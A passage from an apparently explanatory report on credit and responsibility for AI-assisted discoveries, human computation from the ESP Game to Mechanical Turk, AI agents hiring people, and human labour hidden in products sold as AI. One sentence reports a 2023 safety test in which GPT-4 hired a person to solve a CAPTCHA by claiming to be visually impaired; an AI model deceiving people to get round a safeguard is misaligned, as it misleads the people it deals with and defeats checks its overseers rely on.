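The hypothesis is therefore proved, although no person has read the whole proof. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Within two days, Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others stated in classical terms but doesn't prove any of them outright. A much shorter Lean proof, about 76,000 lines, followed on 25 November and also passed Rubinstein's checks.

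### An algorithm and an enzyme

Two other discoveries from the same autumn are useful comparisons because people seem to have contributed very little to one, and nobody agrees how much they contributed to the other.

The first concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle made up of a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true. The task is to find out whether all the conditions can hold at once. Thirty yes-or-no choices allow about a billion combinations, and sixty allow about a billion billion. Better methods avoid trying them all, but according to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method must take at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles with n choices, where c is some fixed number above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*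 (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October with no human input. People had built the model, but apparently nobody had a role like Alpöge's.

The second is a biological discovery that Anthropic announced in September 2026. It said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that he did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

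Anthropic replied, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026), that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them. If that is right, the Copenhagen work didn't reach the agents by either route. Two teams searching the same kind of data can also find the same thing independently. But the reply has no bearing on Mestre's other suspicion, that a biologist told the agents where to look, since a biologist could have done that without seeing the Copenhagen work.

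### Whose ability explains the result?

An archer may hit the target because she aims well, or because a gust of wind corrects a bad shot. She deserves credit only in the first case. Ernest Sosa, John Greco and other philosophers apply this idea to knowledge. On their *virtue account*, someone knows something when she believes the truth because of her own intellectual abilities, and not through luck or somebody else's skill.

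The usual objection to the virtue account is that we can gain knowledge by trusting others, even when little of the credit is ours. In Jennifer Lackey's example, a visitor to Chicago asks the first adult he sees for directions to a famous tower. The passer-by gives the right directions, and the visitor now knows the way, although the passer-by's knowledge explains most of the visitor's success. Defenders of the virtue account can answer that the visitor used some ability, since he wouldn't have believed a small child or a man who was obviously joking. But requiring less ability for knowledge also means that a person earns less credit for knowing something.

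The internet makes this problem worse. Paul Smart, who worked on Digital Andy, doubts whether people can gain knowledge by making the internet part of their minds. Someone who automatically endorses whatever she finds online comes close to meeting the conditions of the extended mind thesis. But if her belief is true, the credit belongs to the search engine or to whoever wrote the page. She can earn some credit by checking what she finds, but then she is consulting a source. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* said the same of people who use chatbots sensibly.

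The Riemann proof fits neither description very well. Alpöge checked the argument with Lean, which he had excellent reasons to trust, so he neither followed every step nor simply took Claude's word for it. Most people would say he knew the theorem was true, as did anyone who understood what Lean does and compiled the code. Dozens of people came to know it this way over a weekend, so that knowledge can't be what earns credit for the discovery.

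The account gives a more useful answer if we ask whose ability explains why the search succeeded. For the Riemann proof, Alpöge's ability explains the choice of direction, and Claude's explains much of why that direction worked. For the 3-SAT algorithm, nobody's ability at solving the problem seems to explain the success. The people who trained the model deserve credit for the model, as chess programmers do for a chess computer, but a chess programmer doesn't get credit for a brilliant move she could never have found. For the enzyme system, the answer depends on what people told the agents. If they said "Search these databases for anything unusual", the software would deserve most of the credit, but if they supplied a list of promising gene families, whoever wrote the list would deserve a good deal of it.

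### Was it an achievement?

The philosopher Sven Nyholm asks whether what people do with AI can still be their achievement. In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2021) treat achievement as a matter of degree. It depends on how valuable the result is, how the person's actions contributed to it, what they put into it, and whether they acted voluntarily. They worry that machines will increasingly produce valuable things that are nobody's achievement.

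Alpöge does well by this standard. The result is extremely valuable, his choices affected where the search went, and he had spent years learning what he would need. He also mentions working through the night. The proof is less of an achievement than if he had found everything himself, but mathematicians have always used other people's theorems, and nobody thinks less of them for it. His case seems new because the help included original ideas about the problem he was trying to solve.

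The 3-SAT algorithm is close to what Danaher and Nyholm fear, because it is a major discovery and apparently nobody had to work out anything difficult to get it. Fields medalist Timothy Gowers drew a similar conclusion about an earlier case, in which OpenAI's model disproved a conjecture in geometry in May 2026. The model used difficult mathematics that people had developed, but Quanta Magazine quotes Gowers as saying that nobody had credited the solution to a human, "and nor should it be in my view".

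The enzyme system is harder to judge, partly because as of early October nobody knew what it did. If Mestre is right about the overlap, the Copenhagen researchers may have achieved more than anyone at Anthropic, even though Anthropic announced its finding first. The Copenhagen researchers did the research themselves, while the agents needed less than a day. Scientists usually give priority to whoever publishes first, but that rule works better when finding something takes about as long as writing it up.

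People can also contribute after the proof exists. McBurnett describes a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao argued for giving less prestige to being first and more to "proof digestion", which means explaining, refereeing and improving proofs. Whoever finds out why the Riemann hypothesis is true, in Buzzard's sense, will have done something that neither Alpöge nor Claude had done by 20 November. AI may do much of that work too, as it did for Rubinstein's guide.

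### Names on papers

For a long time nobody needed to decide exactly what authorship meant. David Holmes, a mathematician at Leiden, told Quanta Magazine that authorship "bundled together a lot of things", and his list can be applied to the Riemann proof.

| What an author traditionally does | The Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Has the idea | Alpöge and Claude, building on a result from OpenAI |
| Writes the text | Mostly Claude, to judge by the length |
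| Takes responsibility, and would be embarrassed by a mistake | Alpöge |
| Answers questions about the work | Alpöge on the strategy, but not yet on all the details |
| Gains or loses a reputation for ability | Alpöge, though people will also judge Claude by it |

Journals mostly decide authorship by who can take responsibility for the work. *Nature* and *Science* both announced in January 2023 that they would not accept an AI system as an author, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, banned it too that May. Its reason was that a chatbot cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, considers systems that can carry out research independently and reaches the same conclusion. On this view, an AI might do all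 the work and still not be an author, because it cannot be held morally responsible for its contribution.

Mathematicians have their own statement, the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which thousands have signed. It asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and states that credit and responsibility "continue to belong to humans". Not all AI companies follow it. Since May, OpenAI has put only the company's name on its mathematical results, while Anthropic has listed Claude as the author. Google DeepMind still names its researchers.

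Naming Claude is more informative than naming a company because it gives readers some idea of where the mathematics came from. But a reader who finds a mistake needs someone to write to. Hexagon, a new server for mathematical papers, requires a person to take responsibility for each paper, often under the words "Contributed by". That person must separately disclose how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it they understand. Alpöge could have made these disclosures honestly, and they would have given readers more information than a list of authors does.

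### Patents

United States patent law requires an inventor to be human. A federal appeals court decided this in *Thaler v. Vidal* in 2022, after a computer scientist named his AI system as the sole inventor on two patent applications. The court did not decide what happens when a person and an AI work together.

In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance requiring each person named as an inventor on an AI-assisted invention to have contributed significantly, as judged by the test courts use for joint inventors. It replaced this guidance in November 2025 with a version that treats AI as an instrument, like laboratory equipment, and applies the joint-inventor test only when there are several human inventors. A person must now have conceived the invention, which means forming in their mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention".

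Suppose a chemist asks an AI for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and it gives her one that works. Before she asked, she had only a goal. After reading the answer she has a complete idea of the molecule, but anyone who reads a patent also gets a complete idea of the invention without having conceived it. If no person conceived the molecule, nobody can patent it, so the chemist has a reason to describe the AI as a mere instrument and emphasize her own part. An AI company that wants to advertise its model has the opposite incentive and may understate what its staff did. Neither will necessarily lie, but their accounts of who did what are weak evidence without the records.

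None of the three discoveries would be straightforward to patent. US law doesn't allow patents on theorems, algorithms considered as pure mathematics, or DNA sequences as they occur in nature. Someone could try to patent an engineered version of the enzyme system, but would have to state a specific use for it.

### Answering for work one did not do

A biologist sets a research agent to work on Friday evening and finds a finished paper on Monday. She reads it for two hours and submits it under her own name. The agent has confused milligrams with micrograms, so one dose is a thousand times too high. She did almost none of the work, yet she is the obvious person to blame, because she chose to submit the paper, she could have checked the dose, and readers relied on her name.

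She could be to blame for the paper's error without deserving credit for its findings. She would deserve credit only if her abilities helped to explain the findings, but releasing the paper when she should have known better would be enough to put her at fault for the error. Similarly, a newspaper editor can be to blame for a false story that a reporter wrote.

Pennock says scientists who use such agents have a duty to oversee them carefully, disclose what the agents contributed, and answer questions and concerns about the research. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, goes further and defines a text's author as someone who can answer for it. He was responding to Denmark's culture minister, who had said that an entrepreneur who used AI on his autobiography had not written the book himself. Bjerre's definition would make the entrepreneur the author if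 he can explain and defend what the book says. It would not help the biologist much, because after two hours' reading there is probably a lot in the paper that she can't defend.

The medical editors' rules require an author not only to accept responsibility for the work but also to have made a substantial contribution to it, which keeps senior scientists from adding their names to papers they had little to do with. Applied strictly, this requirement would exclude the biologist as well as the agent, leaving the paper with no author. Journals will have to decide whether supervising an agent is a substantial contribution. If their standard is too loose, an author's name on a paper may show only that the person agreed to be listed.

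Someone who can't understand all of a result can still act responsibly by arranging a check that doesn't depend on understanding it. Alpöge did this when he published the Lean code and held back the 250,000 pages. No program like Lean exists to check the biologist's dose or Anthropic's enzyme system. A person has to check the dose against the original measurements, and testing the enzymes takes months of laboratory work, so checking an agent's result will often take far longer than producing it did.

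## The ESP Game, reCAPTCHA and Mechanical Turk: people as steps in a program

So far this report has described people using AI in their own work, but a program can also rely on people for the steps it can't do. This is called *human computation*. The modern use of the term comes from the computer scientist Luis von Ahn's 2005 thesis. Software then could not reliably name what was in a photograph or read a smudged line of old print.

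### Replacing computers with people

Quinn and Bederson, in *Human Computation* (2011), compared existing definitions of human computation and found that they shared two conditions. The problem has to be one that a computer might someday solve, and the computer system has to direct what the people do. Wikipedia does not meet the second condition because its contributors choose which articles to write. Neither does PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by the links between them, because people made those links for their own reasons, in some cases before PageRank existed.

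*Crowdsourcing* means using an open call to give a large, undefined group a job that an employee would normally do. A company that invites the public to design its next T-shirt is crowdsourcing, but no program directs the designers. Quinn and Bederson write that human computation replaces computers with people, while crowdsourcing replaces employees with members of the public. The two overlap in jobs that both computers and employees already did, such as translation.

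Human computation can involve just one person. A translator is doing human computation if her software sends her the sentences it translates with low confidence and inserts her answers into the text, but not if she decides which sentences to leave to the software.

People need a reason to take part. In 2007 thousands of volunteers searched more than 560,000 satellite images for the computer scientist Jim Gray, who had gone missing on a sailing trip, but they didn't find him. Few computations inspire that kind of effort, so designers have relied on fun, money, or attaching the work to something people want to do anyway.

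### The ESP Game

Von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built the ESP Game to collect the labels that search engines needed to find pictures. The name refers to extrasensory perception, because players had to guess what a stranger was thinking. The game paired two people at random over the internet and showed them the same picture. They could not communicate or see each other's guesses. Each typed words until both had typed the same one. The game then stored that word as a label, gave them points and showed the next picture. They had two and a half minutes to get through 15 pictures.

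The players shared only the picture, so their best strategy was to type what was in it. Once enough pairs had agreed on "dog", the game banned that word for the picture, and later pairs had to agree on another, such as "beach" or "ball".

In four months of 2003, 13,630 people playing the ESP Game produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 pictures. Pairs of players agreed on an average of 3.89 labels a minute. Von Ahn and Dabbish calculated that at that rate, 5,000 people playing around the clock would need 31 days to label the roughly 425 million images Google then indexed. They also asked 15 people to judge the labels on 20 pictures. The judges said they would have used about 85% of the words themselves and that fewer than 2% made no sense. The sample was small, but the results were good enough for Google to license the game in 2006.

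### reCAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to keep out automated programs, originally by asking visitors to read distorted letters. Von Ahn, who had helped to invent it, later put this reading to use with reCAPTCHA, through which visitors helped to digitise old books and newspapers.

Two text-recognition programs read each scanned page. If their readings of a word differed, reCAPTCHA showed the word to a visitor alongside a second word whose correct reading was already known. The visitor had to type both and couldn't tell which was which. If she got the known word right, reCAPTCHA treated her as human and counted her reading of the unknown word as one vote. Each program's reading counted as half a vote, and a reading needed two and a half votes to be accepted, so two people who agreed with one of the programs were enough. About two thirds of the words needed only two people. If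 people disagreed, reCAPTCHA showed the word to more people.

Von Ahn and his colleagues tested the method in 2008 on 24,080 words from old *New York Times* articles. It got 99.1% of the words right, compared with 83.5% for ordinary text-recognition software, and matched the accuracy that professional transcription firms promised. In its first year, people solved 1.2 billion of these tests and deciphered 440 million words. If each test took ten seconds, they spent about 3.3 million hours on them, although many would have had to solve some other CAPTCHA anyway.

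Nobody paid the people who solved reCAPTCHAs. Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009, and a woman who had to solve one to open an email account later sued, arguing that the company had profited from her unpaid work. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2016, partly because typing one extra word takes only a few seconds. That reasoning is sensible for one visitor, but it doesn't settle who should benefit from the combined 3.3 million hours of work.

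### Mechanical Turk

In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen showed the Austrian court a machine that seemed to play chess. A life-sized figure in Turkish dress sat behind a cabinet, and Kempelen opened the cabinet's doors to show the audience the clockwork inside. A strong player was hiding behind the clockwork on a sliding seat. He followed the game from below using magnets in the pieces and moved the figure's arm with levers. The machine toured Europe and America for decades and beat Napoleon.

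In 2005 Amazon named a website after the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing machine with a man hidden in its cabinet. The site let a programmer write code that requested human work much as it would request a calculation. The code sent out a task, such as "Does this photograph show a shop front?", with a price and the number of workers needed. Workers picked tasks from a list, and their answers went back to the code. Amazon sold the service as "artificial artificial intelligence". The name Mechanical Turk is slightly inaccurate, because the man in the cabinet chose every move and the machinery only carried out his decisions. On Amazon's site, the customer's code controlled which questions were sent to workers and how their answers were used.

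About 90% of the tasks paid ten cents or less when Quinn and Bederson wrote. Hara and colleagues later recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks and reported in 2018 that the median worker earned about $2 an hour. Only 4% earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. Hourly earnings were low partly because workers spent unpaid time on activities such as looking for tasks or doing work that a customer then rejected.

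In 2008 Snow and colleagues tested whether cheap work on Mechanical Turk could be good by having workers rate the emotions in news headlines. One worker was less reliable than an expert, but the average of about four workers' ratings was as good as one expert's.

### How a vote improves the answer

Suppose three workers vote on whether a photograph shows a shop front, and each is right 80% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, and a majority of five is right 94.2% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet published this reasoning in 1785, in a work about juries and elections. By the same reasoning, voting reduces accuracy when each worker is usually wrong. On trick questions that each worker gets right 40% of the time, a majority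 of five is right only 32% of the time.

The calculation assumes that workers make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that each worker tosses a coin for each photograph. On heads he copies the answer of a popular AI system, which is also right 80% of the time, and on tails he decides for himself. Every worker is still right 80% of the time, so testing each worker's accuracy would not reveal the copying.

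| Workers voting | All decide independently | Each copies the same AI half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 85.7% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 84.9% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80.4% |

After the first few workers, hiring more makes the result worse. When the AI is wrong, each worker has only a 40% chance of being right, so a large group will almost always vote for the AI's mistake. If everyone copies the AI every time, the vote is right 80% of the time however many people take part, so the customer gains nothing by paying more than one of them.

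Some Mechanical Turk workers already hand their tasks to language models. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that between 33% and 46% of them had used one. The sample was small, and workers are more tempted to delegate a summary than a yes-or-no question about a photograph. But chatbots have since become much better at both.

People can share errors without any AI. Players of the ESP Game scored when their labels matched, so they tended to type obvious words. Weber, Robertson and Vojnović wrote a program that played the game without looking at the pictures. It predicted the next label from the words the game had already banned, as a person might guess "blue" if "sky" and "sea" were banned. It agreed with its human partner on 69% of the pictures. Agreement between strangers was therefore weaker evidence about a picture than one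 would expect from the game's design.

Known-answer questions like reCAPTCHA's can catch people who aren't trying. They are worse at catching errors that many people share, because the questions a designer can already answer tend to be easy. The best check is automatic. In Foldit, a game in which players fold proteins, software scores each shape by how stable it would be, so a single player with a good idea can beat everyone else. Lean similarly checks mathematicians' proofs, but most human computation deals with questions for which no such check exists.

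### Find, fix and verify

Voting also works only when answers can match, and two people who shorten the same paragraph will almost never write the same words. Relying on one person for the whole job is risky too. Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who built a word-processor add-in called Soylent in 2010, found that about 30% of the answers to open-ended tasks on Mechanical Turk were poor. When they asked for corrections to a paragraph full of mistakes, one worker changed a single character. Others rewrote sentences that had nothing wrong with them.

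Soylent divided such jobs into three stages and gave each stage to different workers. Suppose the text contains the sentence "At this point in time, the committee is not in favour of the plan."

- *Find.* About ten workers each mark a passage that could be shorter. Soylent keeps the passages that at least a fifth of them marked, say "At this point in time".
- *Fix.* A few other workers each rewrite only that passage. They suggest "Now", "Currently" and "Never".
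- *Verify.* A third group votes out bad suggestions. "Never" goes, because it changes the meaning, and the writer chooses between the other two.

Because each worker in the *fix* stage gets a specific passage to work on, a lazy worker can no longer pick the easiest mistake and ignore the rest, and an over-eager one can't rewrite the whole paragraph. Voting also becomes possible again, since people can agree on whether "Never" is a fair replacement even if they would have written different sentences themselves.

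Soylent's shortening tool cut texts to between 78% and 90% of their original length. Its proofreading tool found 67% of the errors in a set of test passages, while the word processor's checker found 30%. Each paragraph cost more than a dollar, and the writer had to wait for workers to finish. Language models now do the same job in seconds. This fits Quinn and Bederson's definition, which covers only problems that computers might eventually solve.

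### Are the people part of the machine?

Neither the ESP Game nor reCAPTCHA could do anything useful without people. But that dependence alone doesn't make people part of the system, just as depending on a tool doesn't make it part of a mind. In *Human-Extended Machine Cognition*, Smart argues that people can nevertheless be parts of a machine's thinking, which reverses the extended mind thesis. He sets three conditions: we must be willing to call the process cognitive, people and technology must carry it out together, and the technology must be mainly in control. Without that control, the technology would be extending the people.

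His main example is a system by Steve Branson and colleagues that identifies birds in photographs. Few people can recognise an indigo bunting, and the image software of the time often couldn't either, but almost anyone can see whether a bird has a blue belly. The software analysed the picture and, unless it was already confident of the answer, asked a person whichever question would narrow down the species most. It then used the person's reply to choose the next question.

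Smart supports his claim with Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers sort photographs of galaxies by shape. If software took over the sorting, everyone would count it as part of the system that classifies galaxies. The volunteers do the same job, so Smart thinks we should count them too. The argument has the same form as the one about Otto's notebook, and Rupert could give the same kind of answer, that Galaxy Zoo's software depends on the volunteers without including them. But Smart has an easier case to make than Clark and Chalmers did, because Galaxy Zoo's designers included a step for people in the system, while nobody designed Otto's brain to use a notebook.

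Smart rejects Clark's view that extended thinking always has a living organism at its centre. He agrees that something has to choose the tools and keep them in use, but sees no reason it has to be alive. The bird software used people when its own analysis fell short, much as a person uses paper when a sum gets too long.

Smart expects two objections. The first is that machines do not think, so there is nothing for people to extend. He replies that this is hard to maintain for anyone who believes that a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. He also applies the parity principle to machines, and identifying a bird clearly meets it. The second objection is that cognition requires representations with a meaning of their own, as Adams and Aizawa would insist. Smart replies that a machine that includes people may meet this requirement more easily, because human brains are ideally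 placed to supply such representations. This reply is clever, but it also helps his opponents, who can say that the people did all the real thinking.

The other objection is that people make poor components. Otto's notebook is always to hand, whereas a volunteer may be asleep, bored or joking. In *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, Smart answers that the internet has made people in general almost as available to a machine as objects are to a person. This is true only of the crowd as a whole, so if people are parts of such a machine, they are replaceable ones. The ESP Game did not need any particular player among its 13,630, and a voting scheme is designed so that the system does not have to trust any individual voter.

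Smart thinks the condition about control is the hardest to apply. The automaton of 1770 fails it because the hidden player controlled the machine. reCAPTCHA comes closer to the bird system, because it kept sending a disputed word to new people until it had enough votes. Smart also imagines a system that shows people five pictures of Mars a second and monitors their brain activity for signs that they have noticed a crater, so they don't have to type or speak. The word "component" fits these people better than it fits the volunteers of Galaxy Zoo, and they would have much less chance to object to what the system was doing.

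In the bird system, Smart gives the technology most of the credit for successes and most of the blame for failures. This is plausible if he means that the software's choice of questions best explains the result. But the software isn't morally to blame, because it could not have understood that it was doing something wrong. Moral blame belongs to a volunteer who lies about the blue belly, or to designers who never tested the questions.

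### Schneider's global brain

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024) that AI services are joining into worldwide networks, that one or more of these will become a "global brain", and that the people connected to it will be among its nodes. A camera that films a beach only sends information, while someone scrolling through social media also receives it, and what she sees next depends on what she looked at before. Schneider calls people who are connected in this way, even if only through a phone, dynamical nodes.

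Schneider defines a global brain as a *complex adaptive system*. Like an economy, it consists of parts that adjust to one another, and its behaviour can be hard to predict from the rules the parts follow. It would draw on much of the internet and have many of the abilities of a human brain. It might pursue its own goals, or an organisation might control it. Schneider does not claim that it would be conscious.

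Her main safety concern is what she calls the megasystem control problem. Companies test and correct their own products, but rival companies' products also interact, and no company or government has authority over all of them. She says testing a single chatbot is like studying one bird to explain a flock. She adds that users and even specialists may be unable to tell where a network begins and ends, because one app can serve several networks at once. This is social coupling, a problem described in the 2019 survey of AI characteristics, on the scale of the whole internet.

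The argument depends on whether any network is integrated enough to count as a global brain, and Schneider offers little evidence that one is. She says she has not fully defended this premise, because such a system could have hidden abilities. She expects it to come true within five to ten years if it hasn't already. She doesn't measure how closely the services are connected. Secret government systems may exist, as she suggests, but nobody can count them as evidence without knowing what they do. Her example of AI systems organising themselves is an experiment inside a closed game built by one company, OpenAI, where simulated hide-and-seek players learned to hoard objects.

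Showing that people are nodes is much easier, but only because Schneider's definition requires so little. A person and a feed that influence each other are coupled, but that doesn't settle whether the person is part of anything larger. Schneider doubts that using a laptop makes a network part of someone's mind, though she thinks a well-integrated brain implant could.

Better evidence would be a case where several companies' connected products did something that none of them did when tested alone. Researchers could then disconnect the human users and see whether the behaviour changed. The warning about control applies even without such a result, because testing products separately can miss faults that arise between them, whether or not they form a brain.

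### AI agents that hire people

Schneider also mentions the 2023 safety test in which GPT-4 hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA and claimed to be visually impaired. AI agents can now hire people through a marketplace called RentAHuman. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo built the site in a day and a half and launched it with Patricia Tani on 1 February 2026. An agent can search for people by skill, place and hourly rate, or post a task with a price and wait for applications. The site holds the payment until someone has done the job.

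Typical tasks are making deliveries, taking photographs and attending events. Software may direct this work, but most of it is not human computation in Quinn and Bederson's sense, because tasks like carrying a parcel are not computations. Since the ESP Game, software has become able to label pictures and read old print, but it still lacks a body for physical tasks.

The best figures on how people use the site come from Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. They downloaded all 303 publicly listed tasks on 20 February. Of these, 99 had been posted through channels meant for software. People can use those channels too, so they may have posted some of the 99, and the count would exclude tasks posted by programs that operate the ordinary website. The median price was $25 per worker.

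| Status of the task | Number |
|---|---|
| Open | 168 |
| Cancelled | 50 |
| Assigned to someone | 39 |
| Marked as completed | 37 |
| Partly filled | 9 |

Even the 37 completed tasks may overstate how much work people did. The site recorded no hired worker for 35 of them, which suggests that whoever posted them simply closed them.

The site claimed 539,000 workers after two weeks, and the 303 tasks had attracted 50,953 applications. One of the two researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page and sent in a screenshot as proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes trying to find work there and earning nothing.

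The marketplace has since attracted more people offering to work. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles in December 2026, though that figure does not show how many jobs were completed. The company also seeks human customers there, for instance with a service that puts signs on busy street corners. On its profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator, it lists data collection for AI and robotics firms and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. But in October, *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) still described the company's success as symbolic. The article's photograph shows someone in Budapest holding a sign that reads "An AI hired me for this job".

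### Who is liable?

Suppose a woman accepts $25 to collect a parcel from an office lobby and leave it at another address. The parcel turns out to belong to someone who never agreed to this. The task describes the errand but not the reason for it, and she cannot tell who wants it done. Mehta and Deshkumar examined 303 tasks and found that 300 described the poster as "human", including all 99 that had come through the software channels.

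JURIST's commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises the AI that does the hiring as a person. The woman therefore can't sue the agent for her $25, and the parcel's owner can't sue it either. But nearly every American state has adopted a uniform law under which programs can make a binding contract even if no human reviewed it. The contract normally binds the person or company that uses the program, though in practice it is hard to find out who that is.

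Many countries treat a person who gets an unwitting stranger to carry out a crime as having committed it himself. The same should apply to someone who set up the agent to steal the parcel, even though the agent recruited the stranger. The woman would usually be innocent of theft because she wasn't dishonest, though a court might decide otherwise if she had ignored obvious warning signs. In common-law countries, she could still owe the parcel's value even if she honestly believed she was allowed to take it.

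The case is harder if nobody intended harm. Suppose a small business tells its agent to recover a lost delivery, and the agent picks the wrong parcel and hires the woman to fetch it. The owner didn't ask for this parcel and may not know that the agent can hire people. A court could find the owner negligent for giving an agent money and access to such a site without limits, but the outcome would depend on what a careful owner should have foreseen. The woman follows the task's instructions. Because she is standing in the lobby, she has the best chance of anyone involved to stop the errand, but she has the least information about whether she should.

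RentAHuman knows more than the worker does. Its servers record whether a task came through a software channel, even when the listing is labeled "human", and it holds the money until the job is done. It could also screen the tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules for spotting fraud and other abuse, which flagged 52 of the 303 tasks with one false alarm. They wrote the rules after reading the tasks, so the rules would probably do less well on new ones. Someone who knew the rules might also get past them by rewording a request, for example by describing a stolen parcel as an ordinary delivery. Showing the worker which channel a task came through, and keeping a verified name for whoever is paying, would not require guessing what the task was for.

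## Human work hidden inside products sold as AI

A worker on RentAHuman may not know that software has hired her. Users of the shopping app Nate, by contrast, thought software was placing their orders. According to US prosecutors, call-centre workers were typing in the orders, and a purchase could not go through until a worker had finished.

Chatbots also depend on human work, but most of it happens during training, when people write and rate answers. The finished model then replies without them. Complaints about "fake AI" often fail to distinguish this work from work people do while a product is in use, although the two raise different problems.

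### The purchases Nate's contractors made by hand

Albert Saniger founded Nate in about 2018. Its app was meant to let people buy from any shop's website with a single tap, instead of choosing options such as a shoe size, entering an address and card number, and confirming the order. He told investors that the app's AI could do this "without human intervention", apart from some "edge cases" in which the AI failed, and he raised more than $40 million.

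In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, announced criminal charges against Saniger in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. Prosecutors allege that the app's automation rate was "effectively zero percent" when he was making these claims. Saniger had bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never completed purchases consistently. Hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed them by hand. Combs (2025) reports that the charges also mention contractors in Romania. Saniger allegedly told employees to keep the automation rate secret and restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it, saying the figures were a trade secret.

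In autumn 2021, as the holiday rush approached, he had Nate's engineers write bots to handle some orders, although he had told investors that Nate did not use "dumb bots". From then on, the bots handled some purchases without a contractor or the AI he had advertised. Even with an honest automation rate, investors would therefore not have known how much of the product was AI.

Running a shopping service from a call centre is legal, but Saniger is charged with deception. He faces one count of securities fraud (broadly, deceiving investors about something that matters to their decision) and one of wire fraud (using electronic communications in a scheme to get money by deception). Each carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, filed a parallel civil suit. Leiva, Kernisky and Magee (2025) call these the first cases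 about "AI-washing", or exaggerated claims about AI, that the SEC and the Justice Department brought under the Trump administration.

The automation rate mattered to investors because it affected how much each additional order would cost. If a contractor costs $6 an hour and needs five minutes for each order, ten thousand orders cost $5,000 in labour and a million cost $500,000. Working software would handle the extra orders for very little, which is why people invest in software companies. Saniger's mention of edge cases did not correct the impression. If the AI had handled 95% of orders, people would have made 50 of every 1,000 purchases, but the indictment alleges that they made practically all of them.

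The indictment came after a 2022 report in The Information, a technology news site, about Nate's use of human labour (Fortune, 2025). Nate ran out of money and sold its assets in January 2023. No plea, trial or verdict appears to have been publicly reported as of early December 2026, so the allegations remain unproven.

If the allegations are true, Nate could have removed its AI without most customers noticing, but it needed the call centre, at least until it had the bots. According to Combs, Saniger came under scrutiny after a natural disaster struck the Philippines. A disaster there should have little effect on an app that runs on software.

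### Amazon's Just Walk Out shops

In shops that use Amazon's Just Walk Out system, customers pick up what they want and leave without stopping at a till. Cameras and shelf sensors track what they take, software calculates the bill, and the receipt arrives later. In 2024 The Information reported that more than 1,000 people in India worked on the system and that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, compared with Amazon's reported target of 50.

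Amazon called this account inaccurate. It said the reviewers mainly labelled video to improve the software, and checked only the small minority of shopping visits in which the software was unsure what someone had taken. It did not say what share of visits this was, and no outsider has audited either account.

The Information and Amazon may have been counting different things. When a reviewer sees a shopper put a yoghurt back on the shelf, the reviewer's correction can both fix that shopper's receipt and help train the next version of the software. If The Information counted every visit that a person looked at, and Amazon counted only those in which a person determined the bill, the first number could be much larger without either being false. Measuring how much the shop depended on people while it was running would require knowing how many receipts waited for a reviewer.

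In a 2020 article, the sociologists Paola Tubaro, Antonio Casilli and Marion Coville distinguished between workers who train AI, workers who verify its output and workers who impersonate it. If the indictment is right, Nate's contractors were impersonating AI. Amazon's reviewers were training and verifying it, perhaps sometimes with the same click. By all accounts, Amazon's cameras and software did some of the work, and the company's dispute with The Information was about how often they needed human help.

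### How ratings shape a chatbot

A language model trained only to predict text will often continue a question instead of answering it. OpenAI described a remedy in a 2022 paper by Long Ouyang and colleagues about InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to some of roughly 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate such answers. For about 33,000 other prompts, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst.

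OpenAI then trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict these rankings. It gives each answer a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

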